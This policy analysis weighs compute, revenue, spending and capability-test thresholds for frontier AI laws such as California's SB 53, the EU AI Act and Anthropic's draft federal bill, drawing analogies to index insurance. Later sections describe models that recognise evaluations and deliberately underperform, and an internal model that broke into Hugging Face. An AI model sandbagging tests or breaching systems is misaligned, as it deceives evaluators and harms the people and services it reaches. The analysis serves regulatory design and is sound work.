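Epoch AI's own forecast is similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and a range from 10 to 80. The forecast leaves out variants that developers make by further training an existing model, so DeepSeek's R1 and its base model count as one. A law that counted every variant separately would cover more models.

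Both forecasts are from spring 2025, and Epoch AI's central case assumes the compute behind the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. If efficient developers are staying below 10^26, as Anthropic's December disclosure suggests, some of the models in the bottom row belong between the two thresholds. Lowering the threshold would then add more models than the table implies, but some of them would be among the most capable.

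Kumar and Manning's central forecast implies that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 53 more models at the end of 2026 than a threshold of 10^26. If covering each model cost $1 million, the lower threshold would cost an extra $53 million. The smallest property loss that SB 53 treats as catastrophic is just over $1 billion, so the lower threshold would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such loss by a little more than five percentage points. At $20 million per model, the extra cost would be $1.06 billion, and the lower threshold would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent a loss of that minimum size.

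This probably overstates the cost, because many of the duties fall on companies rather than individual models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. A developer that already has a safety framework, a security program and an evaluator does not need new ones for its next model.

### The dispute over a federal line

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its framework, and in October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

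Sacks objected the next day in a post on X. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies," but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, after Amodei had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

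The claim about startups is hard to reconcile with the June framework, which covers a developer that passes the compute threshold only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Inflection, a small company with two models at almost exactly 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list, is the sort of developer Sacks seems to have in mind, but it would have no duties under the framework unless it also passed one of the two financial tests.

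The draft bill may differ from the framework. The spokesperson's statement suggests that the draft keeps the condition on company size, but *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) critiques the draft in detail without mentioning who qualifies. If the final bill dropped that condition, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

Sacks also wrote "eventually," and he has a point. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and as the AI business grows, more will earn $500 million from it. The framework addresses this with a review of the criteria at least once a year. But it doesn't specify how to treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's large open model. A big software company might do that with very little compute of its own, so the definition of "develop" could matter more for such companies than the choice between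 10^25 and 10^26. Even so, "most of Silicon Valley" exaggerates the reach of any rule with these financial tests.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP was a reasonable guess in November, since outsiders' estimates for the largest models were in that range. But according to Anthropic's disclosure four days later, most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, exceed the proposed line by less than a factor of ten. The figure may still be right for the largest training runs, including some at other companies, so the disclosure does not refute it outright. However, Sacks's inference from the gap, that the rule would reach developers of less capable systems, now looks weak.

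The disclosure is better evidence against a threshold of 10^26 than for one of 10^25, because the calculation depends on how many dangerous models lie between the two thresholds, and the disclosure does not show that.

It is fair to suspect Anthropic's motives, because a large company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals find expensive. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect the company more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently. That is true of the number of models covered, but less so of the cost. If Anthropic already has models above 10^26 FLOP, as seems likely, it has to maintain a safety framework anyway, and covering more models would mostly add paperwork. A company whose best model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would go from no duties to all of them. Because of the size condition, this company is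 probably not a startup, but it could well be a competitor.

The bill also has critics on the safety side. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects, Hashim reports, that the draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public (b), but not the harm from leaving the model available (a).

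Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. All this keeps the burden of a false alarm small, which favors a low threshold, but it also means covering a dangerous model may achieve little.

The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal threshold of 10^25 would therefore replace the states' threshold of 10^26 rather than add to it, and the state laws would no longer cover anything the federal rule missed. Anthropic has since said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will be revised.

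Much of the disagreement is about a, the cost of a miss. Amodei's case for legislation rests partly on the risks of biological attacks and loss of control. Sacks, by contrast, has suggested that fears of harm from AI are overblown and told an interviewer, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Someone who believes that should prefer a high threshold even if Anthropic is right about compute. For the duties in the June framework, which would mostly require large companies to test, report and protect their models, 10^25 still seems the better choice. If the danger is overblown, a higher threshold could save money, but not much, because false alarms under these duties are cheap.

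### Doing without a threshold

Some critics of compute thresholds would abandon them and judge each model by its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, apparently from autumn 2024, argues that this would hurt startups most. Without some filter, every new model would have to be tested for risks. Large companies could afford that, but for many startups it would be "a death knell." The article adds that the usual alternatives, such as the number of users, track capability even less well than compute does.

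In the example with 100 models, testing everything finds the one dangerous model that the 10^25 line misses, but it also raises 59 more false alarms. It is therefore justified only if a miss does more than 59 times as much harm as a false alarm. In reality, testing everything would probably raise even more false alarms for each dangerous model it finds, because there are far more small models than in the example. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the number of models above 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more, roughly ten times its count at 10^25, and there are thousands below 10^23.

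The article assumes that the leading models are the ones trained with the most compute, which is now in doubt. Even without that assumption, the argument about small firms holds as long as most small models are harmless, because testing them all would then be largely a waste.

This does little to answer Sacks, who does not want to test every model. He prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes, and there is no threshold to set and no paperwork for a harmless model. The EU is adding similar strict liability rules, which start on December 9, 2026. A country can also have both systems. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits.

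Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. A developer worth $50 million that causes $1 billion in damage goes bankrupt and leaves at least $950 million of the loss with the victims, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Liability is therefore weakest for small companies with dangerous models, which a threshold with a revenue condition also leaves out.

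## Which changes to compute rules would reduce the mismatch?

The most useful change would be to cover the leading AI developers as companies, including every model they train, instead of deciding model by model. Regularly updating a compute threshold would correct most of the mismatch caused by better training methods, but it would not help with models that differ in capability despite equal compute. Adding a second trigger can reduce misses if a model has to meet only one of the two conditions, but can increase them if it has to meet both. Audits of suspicious models below the threshold would also help if regulators had the staff for them. The European Commission can already update its threshold and designate models below it, but there is no public sign that it has done either. California's officials have neither power.

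### Moving the line

Lowering a compute threshold as training methods improve would reduce the mismatch. Better methods achieve the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Rainfall insurance has a similar problem when farmers switch to a variety of maize that needs more water. A dry spell that the old plants would have survived can ruin the new ones, so the policy misses more losses unless the insurer resets its trigger.

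The right direction depends on the aim of the rule. A rule against a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, has to lower its threshold as methods improve. A rule for the leading models has to raise its threshold as training runs grow, or it will cover more and more ordinary models. Suppose both rules start at 10^26 FLOP, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year:

| Years later | Fixed danger, threefold progress a year | Fixed danger, sixfold progress a year | Leading models |
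|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After two years, the right thresholds for the two aims differ by a factor of at least 144. Lawmakers who say only that a threshold should "keep up with technology" therefore leave the choice between them largely open.

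Updating the threshold works well for a fixed danger in the earlier worked example with five groups of models. After a year of sixfold progress, the unchanged threshold of 10^26 missed 35% of dangerous models. Lowering it to 1.7 × 10^25 also covers the group at 3.2 × 10^25 and reduces the miss rate to 8%. The false alarm share is only 6%, because most of the newly covered models have become dangerous.

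But updating only corrects for the average improvement in methods. With the wider spread between models that real data suggest (σ = 0.63), the example had a miss rate of 18% on the day the rule began, even though the threshold was then exactly where lawmakers wanted it. A falling threshold also eventually reaches smaller developers. If it fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^23 in less than four years, and hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 by 2025. Since small developers gain less from new methods, a regulator should probably lower the threshold more slowly as it approaches their level.

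The EU's test for systemic risk compares a model with the most advanced ones, which is mostly a reason to raise the compute threshold. The threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023, and raising it fourfold a year for three years would bring it to about 6 × 10^26. By Anthropic's account, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26, so a threshold that high would exclude models that meet the EU's own definition. A threshold for the leading models should be based on the smallest training run among them rather than the largest.

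California's aim is less clear. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed number of deaths or amount of damage, which suggests a falling threshold. But the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, and the statute requires it to keep them focused on models at the frontier. The department could reasonably recommend a move in either direction. If the EU raised its threshold and California lowered its own, California's could become the lower of the two. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, already warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further and complicate compliance.

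In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary "to reflect the state of the art," and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons (ai-act-law.eu).

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. Two earlier proposals would have allowed faster updates. The vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, subject to a board's approval, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation so that the law would keep up with technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed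 that power to satisfy the bill's opponents.

Neither threshold appears to have changed. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. Two months later, experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. Press coverage from October still gives 10^25 as the threshold.

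California will be slower still. If the department recommends a change in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, on the usual estimates of progress, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 would take between 2 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Lawmakers could avoid the delay by writing a schedule into the law, such as cutting the threshold to a third of its previous level every year. The rate would certainly be wrong, but an imperfect schedule can still be much better than none. If methods actually improve sixfold a year, the scheduled threshold is four times too high after two years, while a fixed one is 36 times too high. Developers would also know the future thresholds when they plan their training runs. But if progress turns out slower than expected, the rule would cover harmless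 models until someone corrected it.

A rule aimed at the leading models could tie its threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning also examined a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They expected it to catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a number that a regulator could plan for. Such a rule requires reliable figures for the largest run, which companies rarely publish, and one enormous run could suddenly exempt several capable models.

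### Adding a second trigger

An insurer who distrusts a rain gauge can add a second index, such as satellite images of the crop. If the policy pays when either index shows a drought, it will miss fewer droughts but pay more often when there wasn't one. Paying only when both show a drought has the opposite effect.

Suppose compute misses 35% of dangerous models and some other trigger misses 30%, and that the misses are independent. If meeting either condition is enough, the rule misses a model only when both triggers do:

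0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5%

If a model has to meet both conditions, the rule covers it only when neither trigger misses it:

1 − 0.65 × 0.70 = 54.5%

False alarms change in the opposite direction. Suppose there are 200 dangerous models and 2,000 harmless ones, and the compute trigger wrongly covers 10% of the harmless models while the other trigger wrongly covers 5%.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Miss rate | Harmless models covered |
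|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 70 | 35% | 200 |
| Second trigger alone | 60 | 30% | 100 |
| Either | 21 | 10.5% | 290 |
| Both | 109 | 54.5% | 10 |

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators narrowed coverage further by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

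The revenue test mainly identifies companies that can afford to comply, and has little to do with danger. It identifies those companies reasonably well, but a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product to sell would have only the lighter duties, whatever its models could do. So would a company that earned $80 million last year and $2 billion this year, until the next calendar year.

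Anthropic's proposed federal framework partly closes this gap because high research spending can substitute for high revenue. If the compute test misses 35%, the revenue test 30% and the spending test 20%, and these misses are independent, then the two financial tests together miss only 6% and the whole rule misses 39%. That is better than the 54.5% missed when both compute and revenue are required, but slightly worse than compute alone, because any additional requirement increases the share missed.

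Real triggers are not independent, because companies that train very large models also tend to have high revenues. Among dangerous models, let r be the correlation between a miss by one trigger and a miss by the other. The share that both miss is then

0.35 × 0.30 + r√(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.70)

or about 10.5% + 21.9% × r.

| Correlation between the misses | Miss rate with "either" | Miss rate with "both" |
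|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 37% |
| 0.89, the highest possible here | 30% | 35% |

In the last row, the compute threshold also misses every model that the second trigger misses. Adding the second trigger as an alternative therefore achieves no more than using it alone, and adding it as a requirement causes no extra misses. The revenue test in SB 53 probably adds fewer misses than it would if the two tests' misses were independent, since most of the strongest models come from rich companies. For the same reason, a law that covered developers passing either test would reduce misses by less than the 10.5% figure implies.

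A second trigger is useful if it catches dangerous models that a threshold on training compute misses. A threshold on the developer's total compute, for example, would catch many distilled models. Narrow biological models need their own threshold, like the one in President Biden's revoked executive order. A threshold on the number of users is less helpful for dangerous models that have not been released, such as the internal OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

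A rule that requires both of two conditions can still be a good design if each condition is lenient enough. Elabed, Bellemare and colleagues (2013), in *Managing Basis Risk with Multiscale Index Insurance*, studied a policy for cotton farmers in Mali that pays when yields are low in the farmer's cooperative and also down in the wider district. The cooperative's yield tracks a farmer's losses much more closely than a district average does. But a small group of neighbors could neglect their fields to collect a payment, so the insurer uses the district yield as a check. Simulations suggested that demand would be about 40% higher than for an ordinary index policy at the same price.

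The improvement came from pairing a closer index with a distant one that prevented cheating. Two distant indexes would not have helped in this way. Compute and revenue are both quite distant from danger, so the Malian result offers little support for SB 53's combination. The result does suggest making the requirements less strict. If a lower compute threshold missed only 10% of dangerous models and an easy financial test missed 5%, requiring both would miss 14.5%, compared with 54.5% for the stricter pair.

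### Auditing what the index missed

Flatnes and Carter, in their work on rice farmers in Tanzania, proposed correcting the worst errors of index insurance with a few field visits. The insurer ordinarily bases payments on a satellite estimate of the harvest. If the estimate shows no loss but the farmers report one, the insurer sends someone to measure the crop. The insurer pays for visits only in disputed cases, and a farmer whose crop has failed no longer has to rely on the satellite alone.

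A regulator could audit only the most suspicious models below a compute threshold. Suppose 50 models are dangerous, and 20 of them are among 1,000 models below the threshold, so the rule misses 40% of the dangerous models. Auditing all 1,000 at $100,000 each would cost $100 million. Auditing the 50 most suspicious would cost $5 million, and if those audits found 12 of the dangerous models, the miss rate would fall to 16%.

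The hard part is deciding which models are suspicious. Unlike a farmer who has lost a crop and will ask for an audit, a developer below the threshold wants to stay there and has no reason to tell anyone that its model is more capable than its compute suggests. That information has to come from somebody else, such as a customer, an employee or a researcher who tests the model after release.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5*, a copy of the relevant provisions. The criteria it should consider, listed in Annex XIII, include compute, the quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and how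 many people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

DeepSeek's R1 is the sort of model this power could catch, whereas a purely automatic rule would have had no way to include it.

Article 52 also lets a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP argue that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a poorly designed model could present the model's weak test results and ask the Commission to drop the heavier duties. If the Commission refuses, the duties stay. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment, but only after six months.

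The EU can therefore correct both misses and false alarms, but correcting false alarms is much easier. A company above the threshold has the test results, pays for the argument and benefits if it wins. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to find the evidence and do the work itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, which would be about two for each staff member, without counting any models below the threshold.

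There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a provider's rebuttal. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In February, the Commission had dropped the criteria for designating models from its priorities for the year, according to an internal document (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). LexisNexis adds that this may not have ruled out adopting them in 2026. The first test of the Commission's new enforcement powers, in October, concerned incidents at AI labs (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

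The Commission can learn about suspicious models through a complaints tool, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These companies may be the most useful source, because they often compare several models before choosing one and would notice if a supposedly minor model beat the leading ones. But they are unlikely to know about a model that a developer uses only internally.

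SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power to designate a model, and the legislature dropped an early requirement for independent audits from 2030. If that requirement applied only to developers above the threshold, as the Illinois audit does, it would have missed the models that most need a fallback audit, which are those outside the ordinary rules.

### Covering the developer instead of the model

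Some insurers sell an index policy to a farmers' cooperative instead of to its members. The cooperative gets money when the area has a bad year. The index only has to be accurate for the group as a whole, because the cooperative knows the families and can give more to those that lost most.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a similar approach for AI, in which a law would cover the activities as a whole of companies that spend heavily on developing general-purpose AI. Their sample wording uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion and covers anyone who spent more than that on such research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could also count only spending on compute, or set two spending tests and require a company to meet either one or both.

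If a company has 20 models, five of them dangerous, and only two of those five are above the compute threshold, a rule that decides model by model misses three. A rule that covers the company misses none of them, as long as the company looks at all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that was better at mathematics and programming than many larger models. It would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold, but a rule that covered companies would have been unlikely to miss OpenAI.

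A spending test also avoids several disputes about what to count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, when an experimental technique adds nothing to the model, or when a model keeps learning after its release. A covered model might also discover a design that lets its developer train a stronger successor with much less compute. A law based on training compute must address each of these cases, and companies near the threshold will argue for the answer that favors them. A spending test counts the money spent on a run whether or not the run succeeds.

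Rules that apply to a company rather than to each model can cover risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer could fail to protect an important training method from spies, let an employee sabotage its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as a system more capable than any of them alone. Such rules can also require reports at regular intervals or before major changes, so that nobody has to decide whether an adjusted version of an old model counts as a new one.

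Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 makes the proposal more attractive than when it appeared. If a company stayed at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan thinks possible, it would not be a frontier developer under SB 53. A test based on total spending would probably still cover it, because the total includes experiments, synthetic data and teacher models.

Companies could divide their spending among several legal entities so that none of them meets the test, but this problem seems manageable. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators have dealt with it in other areas, for instance with rules that treat banks under common control as one. Few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice. SB 53 already counts a developer's revenue "together with their affiliates," according to the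 law firm Davis Polk.

Failing to catch dangerous models from smaller companies is a much more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and they say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing or using strong models are one possibility, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. If capabilities do spread that widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in better defenses for critical infrastructure, and they argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

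Spending limits also go out of date for some of the same reasons as compute thresholds. As better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of a given capability, more companies can reach it without spending $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending test to need fewer updates because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. That is convincing for a rule meant to cover the leading companies, but not for one meant to cover a specific dangerous capability, which developers below the limit would still reach about as fast as costs fall.

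The proposal would also create some false alarms. A large company might spend $1 billion on general-purpose models that are all mediocre. This seems a minor problem if the duties are moderate, since there would be few such companies and they could handle some paperwork. Defining AI research spending could cause more trouble, because a company that sells both cloud services and AI models might have some freedom to decide which salaries and chips to count.

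As a compromise, a law could cover the whole developer once it trains one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. SB 53 already does this with its safety framework, but its transparency and incident reports still concern only models above the threshold. Extending those duties to every capable model from a covered developer would reduce misses among the leading companies without covering any new companies.

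A compute threshold would still be useful for covering smaller developers. A law could cover every company above a spending limit and any developer that trains a model above, say, 10^25 FLOP, with lighter duties for small firms. This would miss less than either test alone. It would still leave out a capable model like R1 if its developer spent less than the limit, and a power to designate models would be most valuable in such cases.

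### What California's review would change

California's review of its AI safety laws, published on November 18, 2026, proposes going further than any of these changes. According to the Governor of California, the state would set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

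Standards for all developers would eliminate misses in the narrow sense that no model would fall outside the law, but they would also make every harmless model a false alarm. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what they require. Suppose 5,000 companies in California train or modify AI models. A duty that costs each of them $2,000 a year, such as naming a contact person and reporting serious incidents, would cost $10 million in total. It would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. Independent testing at $500,000 per company would cost $2.5 billion, which is more than it would save even if it were certain to prevent one such catastrophe every year.

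The state therefore still needs a way to decide who faces the heavier duties. The governor's announcement applies the baseline to "all AI companies" but refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models," which suggests that the heavier duties might not apply to everyone. If so, a threshold would remain, and the choice of index would matter as much as before. A compute threshold would be more defensible here than in SB 53, because the developer of a capable model that fell below it would still have to meet the baseline and report incidents.

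Wider incident reporting may be the most valuable recommendation for reducing the mismatch. If small developers also had to report escapes and break-ins, the state would learn which models below 10^26 behave like frontier models and could direct audits toward them. The rule would have to define an incident more broadly than SB 53 does to include cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

The shutdown power resembles an emergency payment an insurer makes without waiting for the index. It could apply to a dangerous model of any size, but only after someone had noticed the danger. It would also have limited use against a model whose parameters are already public. The limit on recursive self-improvement concerns an activity inside a company, so it fits better with a rule for developers than a threshold for models.

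Independent testing needs competent testers who don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. Two recent state laws are meant to help. SB 813 sets up a framework for organizations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI worries that evaluators will compete to be the least demanding, a risk these laws would reduce. Bullock called the California report "sharp and tightly focused on the most important things," according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

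None of this is law yet. Newsom ordered the work in September, two years after vetoing SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and he leaves office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, has urged him to call a special session of the legislature or use existing powers before then. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, when the Department of Technology's first review of SB 53's definitions is also due. If the two efforts stay separate, California could adopt new standards for every developer but keep the 10^26 threshold for the duties that matter most.

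## Would rules based on measured capability do better?

Measured capability is a better basis than compute for deciding which safeguards a finished model needs, but a worse one for deciding which models to examine. Capability results are available only after a model has been trained and tested, and a careless test can miss more dangerous models than a compute threshold does. A test score is also an index, so it has its own basis risk. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief science officer recently disagreed in public about one such index, pre-training loss.

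### What a capability trigger would look like

A direct test of a dangerous ability is the measure closest to the harms lawmakers list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. A law could cover any model that raises the success rate by at least 15 percentage points.

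Such a trial needs a lot of people. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 35% with it. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance. The trial would need roughly 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

In their safety frameworks, some developers already name the abilities that would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. A legal trigger based on such abilities would let the state set the threshold instead of the company.

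Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would require less testing, because an evaluator can estimate a model's score from any subset of its benchmarks. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. A law might cover every model that scores at least 155.

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 has an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so its true score could fall on either side of that line. But the index is much more precise than compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch AI's scale, and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. At that pace, Gemini's interval covers about five months of progress, which implies a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 months. The spread in efficiency among models with equal compute (σ = 0.63) equals 5.5 to 7 months of progress, if each year compute grows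 fourfold and methods improve three- to sixfold.

METR's time horizon measures the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours. A law could set its trigger at 40 hours, which legislators would understand more easily than a score of 155 because it is a working week. But the 50% success rate is a research convention, and an attacker may need a lower rate because they can often try again. A model that succeeds at a 100-hour attack 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

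Both measures also cover some dangers better than others. Epoch AI warns that the index and the time horizon concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. They are probably decent guides to a model's hacking ability but could be quite misleading about how much it could help someone make a biological weapon.

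### How tests go wrong

The most worrying errors make a model look weaker than it is. This can happen when testers do too little elicitation, which is the work of getting a model's best performance. Elicitation includes writing good prompts, providing tools and building a scaffold, the software that lets a model act over many steps. These choices matter enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Heim and Koessler cite five- to twentyfold gains from post-training, which suggests how much a weak test could miss.

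In the worked example with five groups of models, suppose a law covers every model that tests at or above the danger level, whatever its compute, and σ is 0.63. A test that understates a model twofold gives it the score of a model with half its effective compute.

| Trigger | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate after a year of sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP | 18% | 38% |
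| Test that is right on average, with a typical random error of a factor of 1.4 | 7% | 4% |
| Test that understates every model twofold | 32% | 19% |
| Test that understates every model fivefold | 65% | 44% |

A good capability test does much better than the compute threshold, and its advantage grows over time because a test for a fixed danger stays valid as training methods improve. At the start, however, a test that understates models' capability by a factor of only about 1.45 misses as many dangerous models as the compute threshold does. The regulator could correct for this by lowering the trigger if the understatement were the same for every model, but it depends on the model and on who tests it. Tests that understate capability do at least avoid false alarms.

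*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the 2024 model of that name, argued that an outside evaluator with shallow access may fail to draw out dangerous abilities that users find later, because users have far more time and better techniques. Scores also depend on computation. On reasoning problems, a score commonly rises from 20% to 80% when a model can use 100 times as much. A test that spends $1 per problem may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could do by spending $100. A legal test would have to specify a budget, and someone would have to repeat it as methods for drawing out abilities improve.

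Newer models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but it recognises half the tasks as tests and completes only 10% of those. It would score 35%. More computation would not correct this, because the model is holding back. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training as pre-training improves, while today's main methods of auditing them get weaker.

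Test questions that a model saw in training cause the opposite error, because they inflate its score. A model that can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised a fifth of the test scores 68%. Memorisation is sometimes easy to spot. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, contain errors, so no model should score much above 93% without having memorised answers. Inflated scores would probably be less of a problem if a high score triggered legal duties, because a developer trying to avoid those duties would gain from a low score, unlike one trying to top a leaderboard. Regulators should therefore worry more about deliberate underperformance.

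Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest possible scores. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, close to the ceiling. A legal trigger set at 90% would now do almost nothing to help lawmakers decide which of the leading models deserves attention. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly with an upper limit on its risk, which they can infer when the model fails a test easier than the real attack. Once a model passes every available test, nobody can set that limit, and a cautious regulator would have to treat the model as dangerous. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved, though a good score on those would not show whether a model can help make a weapon.

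### Timing and cost

Capability results come much later than compute figures. A developer can get some warning by testing partly trained versions, but reinforcement learning at the end of training may add a lot of capability.

Forecasts could fill some of the gap. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compare six ways of predicting how well models will do as agents. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability. A law that relied on the compute-based forecasts would bring back the basis risk it was meant to avoid.

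The delay matters because testing itself can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If the law had required secure testing only for models that scored high on OpenAI's hacking evaluation, the duty would have come too late.

The cost of measuring capability varies a lot. Running public benchmarks on one model is fairly cheap, but a trial with 280 novices at $1,000 each costs $280,000 before the testers pay for laboratories, supervision or experts to grade the results. A large developer can afford such a trial, but requiring one for every small model would cost far more than it was worth.

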